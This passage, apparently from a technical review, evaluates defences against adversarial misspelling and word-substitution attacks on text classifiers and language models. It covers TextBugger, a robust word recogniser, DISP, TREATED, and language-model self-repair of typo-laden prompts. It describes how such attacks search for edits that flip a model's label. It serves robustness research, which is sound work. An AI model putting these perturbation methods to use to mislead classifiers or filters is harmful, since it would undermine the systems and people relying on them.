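A 2018 test of the TextBugger attack shows how much these omissions matter. TextBugger misspells some words and replaces others with similar ones. It changed the labels of 70% to 100% of full film reviews on four commercial sentiment services and one freely available model. After a context-aware spelling checker from Microsoft had processed the altered reviews, the attack succeeded on only 21% to 32% of them. But the attack had selected its changes using the systems without the checker, and the test did not measure accuracy on unaltered reviews after spell-checking. The checker also repaired less than 10% of the substituted words, so an attacker could respond by substituting more words and misspelling fewer.

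### A recogniser built for misspellings

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, used a much harder test. Their attack could add, drop or replace a letter inside a word, or swap two neighbouring letters. It tried every permitted edit of a sentence until one changed the classifier's label, so a sentence counted as correct only if no edit changed the label. The researchers treat the recogniser and the classifier as one model, so the search apparently ran against both.

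Their recogniser represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation, so swapping letters inside a word doesn't change the recogniser's output. A recurrent network then uses the whole sentence to choose the correct word from a vocabulary of 10,000. When it finds no match, the system can leave the word unchanged, pass it to a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, or replace it with a neutral word such as "a".

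The table gives BERT's percentage accuracy on film sentences, with After the Deadline, a free spelling checker, included for comparison. Word errors are the share of words that each system got wrong when almost every longer word contained a typo.

| Defence | Word errors | Clean text | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Spelling checker | 11.2 | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
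| Recogniser, passes unknown words on | 10.2 | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recogniser, consults a second one | 6.9 | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recogniser, substitutes "a" | 10.6 | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

The version that substitutes "a" recovers 66% of the accuracy lost to one edit and lowers accuracy on clean text by 2 points. By the calculation above, it raises overall accuracy if more than about 6% of the texts are attacked. Retraining BERT on attacked sentences helped far less, raising accuracy under one edit only to 47.0%.

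The version with the fewest word errors did not protect the classifier best. To explain this, Pruthi and colleagues measured "sensitivity", the number of different outputs that an attacker can get from the recogniser, relative to the number of edits tried. For a recogniser $W$, edited versions $s'_1$ to $s'_n$ of a sentence $s$, and a function $V$ that converts text into the classifier's input,

$$S=\mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\#\text{unique}\big(V(W(s'_1)),\dots,V(W(s'_n))\big)}{n}\right].$$

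If ten misspellings of "beautiful" lead to three different outputs, the sensitivity is 30%. For a classifier like BERT, which breaks unknown words into pieces, average sensitivity was 30.3% when the recogniser passed unknown words on, 14.7% when a second recogniser handled them and 11.3% when they were replaced with "a". Substituting "a" loses the word, but it leaves the attacker only one possible result instead of dozens of misspellings to try.

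Sensitivity is useful for comparing recognisers under the same attack, but not for comparing attacks. With "a" as the substitute, swaps have a sensitivity of 17.5% and added letters only 0.8%, although swaps did not lower BERT's accuracy and added letters lowered it by about 10 points. This happens because a word allows only a few swaps, so even a single output is a large fraction of $n$.

The best version also depends on the task. On 200 pairs of sentences that BERT had to classify as paraphrases or not, replacing unknown words with "a" lowered clean accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0%, because it replaced correctly spelt names. Passing unknown words on unchanged did not lower clean accuracy, and it gave higher accuracy against one edit, 84.5% compared with 82.5%.

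These results hold only for the edits that the attack could make. The attack never changed the first or last letter of a word, and the recogniser relies on those letters. Some misspellings in *PromptRobust*, such as "Qetermine" and "answex", do change them, and this experiment doesn't show how the recogniser would handle such misspellings.

### Finding the altered words first

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues built DISP in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (2019). Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues later compared it with their frequency detector. One of DISP's two BERT networks decides for each token whether an attack has changed it. The other hides each flagged token and uses the two tokens on either side to predict a vector for the missing word. DISP then inserts the word whose vector is nearest to the prediction. It doesn't have to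 find the original word, since a similar one should lead to the same label. In one of their examples, DISP replaced a misspelt "original" with "imaginative".

Zhou and colleagues altered each text by inserting, deleting or swapping letters, or by replacing a word with a random or similar one. For each kind of change, they made 50 versions of a text and kept one that changed BERT's label, if any did. The table gives average accuracy over the five kinds. The figures for clean text come from a column they left without a heading.

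| Texts | Defence | Clean text | Altered text | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences | None | 92.3% | 63.5% | – |
| Film sentences | Spelling checker | 91.7% | 78.2% | 51% |
| Film sentences | DISP | 92.3% | 80.8% | 60% |
| Film sentences | Both | 92.0% | 85.0% | 75% |
| Full reviews | None | 94.3% | 85.7% | – |
| Full reviews | Spelling checker | 91.9% | 87.8% | 25% |
| Full reviews | DISP | 93.8% | 93.1% | 86% |
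| Full reviews | Both | 94.0% | 90.9% | 61% |

On full reviews, the spelling checker raised accuracy by 2.1 points on altered texts and lowered it by 2.4 on clean ones, so it would lower overall accuracy unless attackers altered more than half of the reviews. About 97% of the words it flagged in the altered reviews were ones the attack had not changed. Customers' own writing contains names, slang and typos, and the checker treats them all as mistakes.

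DISP did better on both counts, but this test was easier than the one Pruthi and colleagues used. Zhou and colleagues trained the detector on the same kinds of changes they tested. They also selected the altered texts by their effect on BERT, and nothing indicates that they took DISP into account. The system did transfer well between datasets. After training on full reviews, it reached 80.1% on altered film sentences, compared with 80.8% for the version trained on film sentences.

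Most of the remaining errors on film sentences were detection errors. When the researchers replaced each flagged word with the true original, accuracy rose only from 80.8% to 84.3%. The remaining 8-point gap to accuracy on unaltered sentences must therefore come from altered words that DISP missed and intact words that it wrongly changed. DISP could also choose the wrong replacement. In a sentence with three misspellings, it changed a misspelt "funny" to "silly", and the classifier labelled the positive sentence negative.

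When the attack replaced words in full reviews with similar ones, DISP found only 21% of the replaced words but recovered 90% of the lost accuracy. This suggests that accuracy can recover for reasons other than restoring the original words. DISP may have been better at finding the few replacements that had changed a label, but a review that only just changed its label may also change back after almost any edit. Zhou and colleagues don't report a control that replaces the same number of random words, which would show how much of the recovery doesn't depend on detection.

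### Blocking instead of correcting

A system can also reject a suspicious text without trying to repair it. In *TREATED*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2021) split the classifier's word vectors into several parts and trained a reference model on each part, with the models sharing their later layers. The reference models usually agree on clean text but tend to disagree on text altered to mislead the full classifier, so TREATED blocks a text when they disagree.

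On full film reviews, the method detected 96% of the texts altered by DeepWordBug and TextBugger when the classifier was a convolutional network, with false-alarm rates of 5% and 6%. With RoBERTa, a much stronger classifier, it detected 59% and 50%, with false-alarm rates of 16% and 13%. The method's success clearly depends on the classifier, although Zhu, Gu and colleagues call it universal because it makes no assumptions about the attack.

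Their probability calculation also assumes that half of all texts are attacked. It gives a text on which the reference models disagree a 95% chance of being an attack, if the models agree on 95% of clean texts and 10% of attacked ones. If only 1% of texts are attacked, the chance falls to about 15%, so most alarms would be false, as with the frequency detector.

They report that TREATED lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on clean reviews only from 90.9% to 88.3%, and call this almost negligible. Such a small drop is hard to reconcile with false-alarm rates of 13% to 36% across four attacks, unless blocked texts weren't counted as errors or RoBERTa got most of them wrong anyway. Blocking also isn't directly comparable with correction, because a blocked text gets no label, whether it came from an attacker or an honest customer.

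### When the old label is the wrong target

All of these tests count a correction as successful if it restores the label of the original text. This assumes that the label is still correct for the altered text. In a film review cited in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT then changed its label from positive to negative, which is arguably correct.

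Morris and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether they agreed that such changes had preserved a text's meaning. The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic search, both below 4, which meant "agree". A grammar checker found more errors after the change in half of TextFooler's texts. When the researchers tightened TextFooler's limits on similarity and grammar to match people's judgements, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

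A changed meaning doesn't always change the correct label, though. In the experiment by Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, people assigned the original sentiment to 93% of the film reviews that TextFooler had successfully altered to fool a classifier. Typos are usually even less likely to change the label. When Pruthi and colleagues had people judge 50 misspelt sentences that had misled a classifier, 48 had kept their sentiment.

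Attacks are much more likely to change the correct answer in tasks that depend on exact wording. Zhou and colleagues also tested DISP on judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. The attacks lowered BERT's accuracy from 85.2% to 12.1%, and DISP raised it to 55.0%. But a misspelling or a random word can easily make an acceptable sentence unacceptable, so many of BERT's supposed errors may have been correct judgements of the altered sentences.

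Invalid attacks can also make the recovery rate misleading. In the invented case above, the attack changed 40 of every 100 labels and the correction restored 25, a recovery rate of 62.5%. Suppose 15 of the 40 texts really had changed sentiment, so only 25 of the new labels were wrong. If the correction restored exactly those 25 labels, it fixed every mistake. The recovery rate would be the same if 15 of the restored labels belonged to the texts that had changed, but then the correction would have fixed 10 mistakes and made 15 new ones.

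The right target depends on whether the change to the text was accidental or deliberate. If a customer typed "bets" but meant "best", the target is the intended text, even if the typed text means something else. If an attacker deliberately writes a review with substituted words, there is no intended original, so the label should match what people take the review to mean.

### Repair by a language model

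In the newest of these experiments, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried several repairs on prompts with typos in 10% of the words. Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 BoolQ questions about passages and 100 GSM8K mathematics problems. In "self-repair", the model rewrote the prompt before answering. The "noise-aware" prompt presumably warned the model about typos without correcting them. They report the results as percentages of the lost accuracy, which the table converts into the change in correct answers out of 100.

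| | Passages, wrong key | Passages, swapped letters | Mathematics, wrong key | Mathematics, swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the typos | −10 | −10 | −16 | −14 |
| Spelling checker | +3 | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| Noise-aware prompt | −15 | −8 | −4 | −7 |
| Self-repair | −60 | −62 | +8 | 0 |

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues report that only the spelling checker had a clearly positive result, with a recovery of 30% on passages with wrong-key typos. That is three more correct answers, which could easily be chance. They attribute the checker's losses on passages with swapped letters to its suggesting real words that were not the intended ones.

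Self-repair had the most extreme results. It recovered half of the loss on mathematics problems with wrong keys but lowered accuracy on passages with wrong keys from 73% to 13%. The researchers attribute this drop to the model rewriting parts of the passage that the question depended on. That may be true, but a model that had lost only the relevant facts should still get roughly half of the yes-or-no questions right by guessing. At 13%, many outputs probably contained no usable answer, perhaps because the rewriting had removed the question or the instruction to answer yes or no.

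In a separate comparison, a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, rewrote the prompts. Accuracy on passages with wrong keys rose from 72% to 80%, slightly above the 79% for clean text. Accuracy didn't change in the other three conditions, although typos had lowered it by about 20 points in mathematics. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the size of the rewriting model is not the problem.

When the 70-billion-parameter model solved mathematics problems itself, it got 95% right with clean text, 90% with wrong keys and 79% with swapped letters. It must therefore have recovered what most of the misspelt problems meant, so it is puzzling that its rewritten versions gave the smaller model no benefit. Either the rewriting introduced new errors or the rewriting prompt worked badly. Analysing the rewritten texts could show which.

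They also built a detect-and-replace defence that uses only the misspelt text. It flags words that are rare, that a small language model assigns a low probability, or that split into unusually many tokens for their length. It then replaces each flagged word with the most common dictionary word within two single-letter edits. Across four models, detection reached F1 scores of 0.77 to 0.81, and the defence restored 67% to 70% of the altered words. Accuracy on clean prompts didn't fall significantly. But accuracy on misspelt prompts didn't improve significantly in any of the eight combinations of model and task, and it fell significantly in one.

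Restoring two thirds of the altered words can easily be too little for a mathematics problem. If a problem contains four altered words and the defence restores each with probability 0.7, independently of the others, it restores all four only 24% of the time. The researchers add that a wrong but fluent word may do more harm than a typo because it doesn't look unusual.

### What correction cannot recover

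When the researchers gave the models the exact tokens of the clean text, accuracy necessarily returned to its clean level in every model. This counts against one explanation that Zhu, Zhang and colleagues give for the failed repairs. They found that restoring clean attention or clean word vectors alone recovers less than restoring both, and they argue that each repair fixes only one of the two. But the repairs are made before the model reads the text, and the model computes both attention and word vectors from the repaired text. The repairs therefore failed because they did not produce the right text.

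Sometimes no repair can recover the original text. Suppose a problem says that a baker made 48 rolls, and a typo changes this to 84. The new number is valid, no rarer than the old one, and consistent with the rest of the problem, so neither a dictionary nor a language model provides a basis for choosing 48. The original can be recovered only if the text repeats the information, for example by also mentioning four dozen rolls. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that correction works where vocabulary and context still determine the original word, but fails on the changed numbers that cause most of the damage in mathematics.

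The point about numbers is convincing, and it also means that the attack set isn't fully valid, because a model that correctly solves the problem with 84 rolls is marked wrong. Such cases reflect lost information, not a weakness in the model or the correction. A fairer test of correction would report problems with changed numbers separately.

Their broader claim, that the damage is irreversible without the clean text, goes too far. They found that a third of the answers became wrong even when the typos had changed no number, and the larger model could still solve most misspelt problems. A better repair could therefore improve accuracy, although the ones they tested did not.

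### Attention as a guide to correction

None of these systems uses an attention map to decide which words to correct. In the closest test, which was small, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues flagged tokens by another internal signal, apparently the size of their vectors, and replaced each one with the nearest known word. This lowered Llama's accuracy by 11 points on passages with wrong-key typos, by 18 on passages with swapped letters, and by 3 on choosing how a text continues. They report that the defence wrongly changed valid words in the passages. The test is little evidence about attention, because they didn't compare this signal with attention weights or any other way of choosing words for the same repair.

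A fair comparison would keep the replacement method and the number of replaced words the same, and choose the words by attention, by another score or at random. For typos, attention would have to outperform a count of how many tokens a word breaks into, relative to its length. In one study, this count identified altered words with F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.75 without running the language model. This kind of fragmentation also predicted wrong answers better than attention to the altered tokens did.

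Attention maps might be more useful for detecting substituted words. A common word such as "neatest" in place of "dullest" needn't split into unusual tokens, and a spelling checker or frequency count is unlikely to flag it. But an attention map would highlight the word only if the model attended to it more than to the rest of the review, and a high weight alone wouldn't show whether the word was a substitute or an important part of the original.
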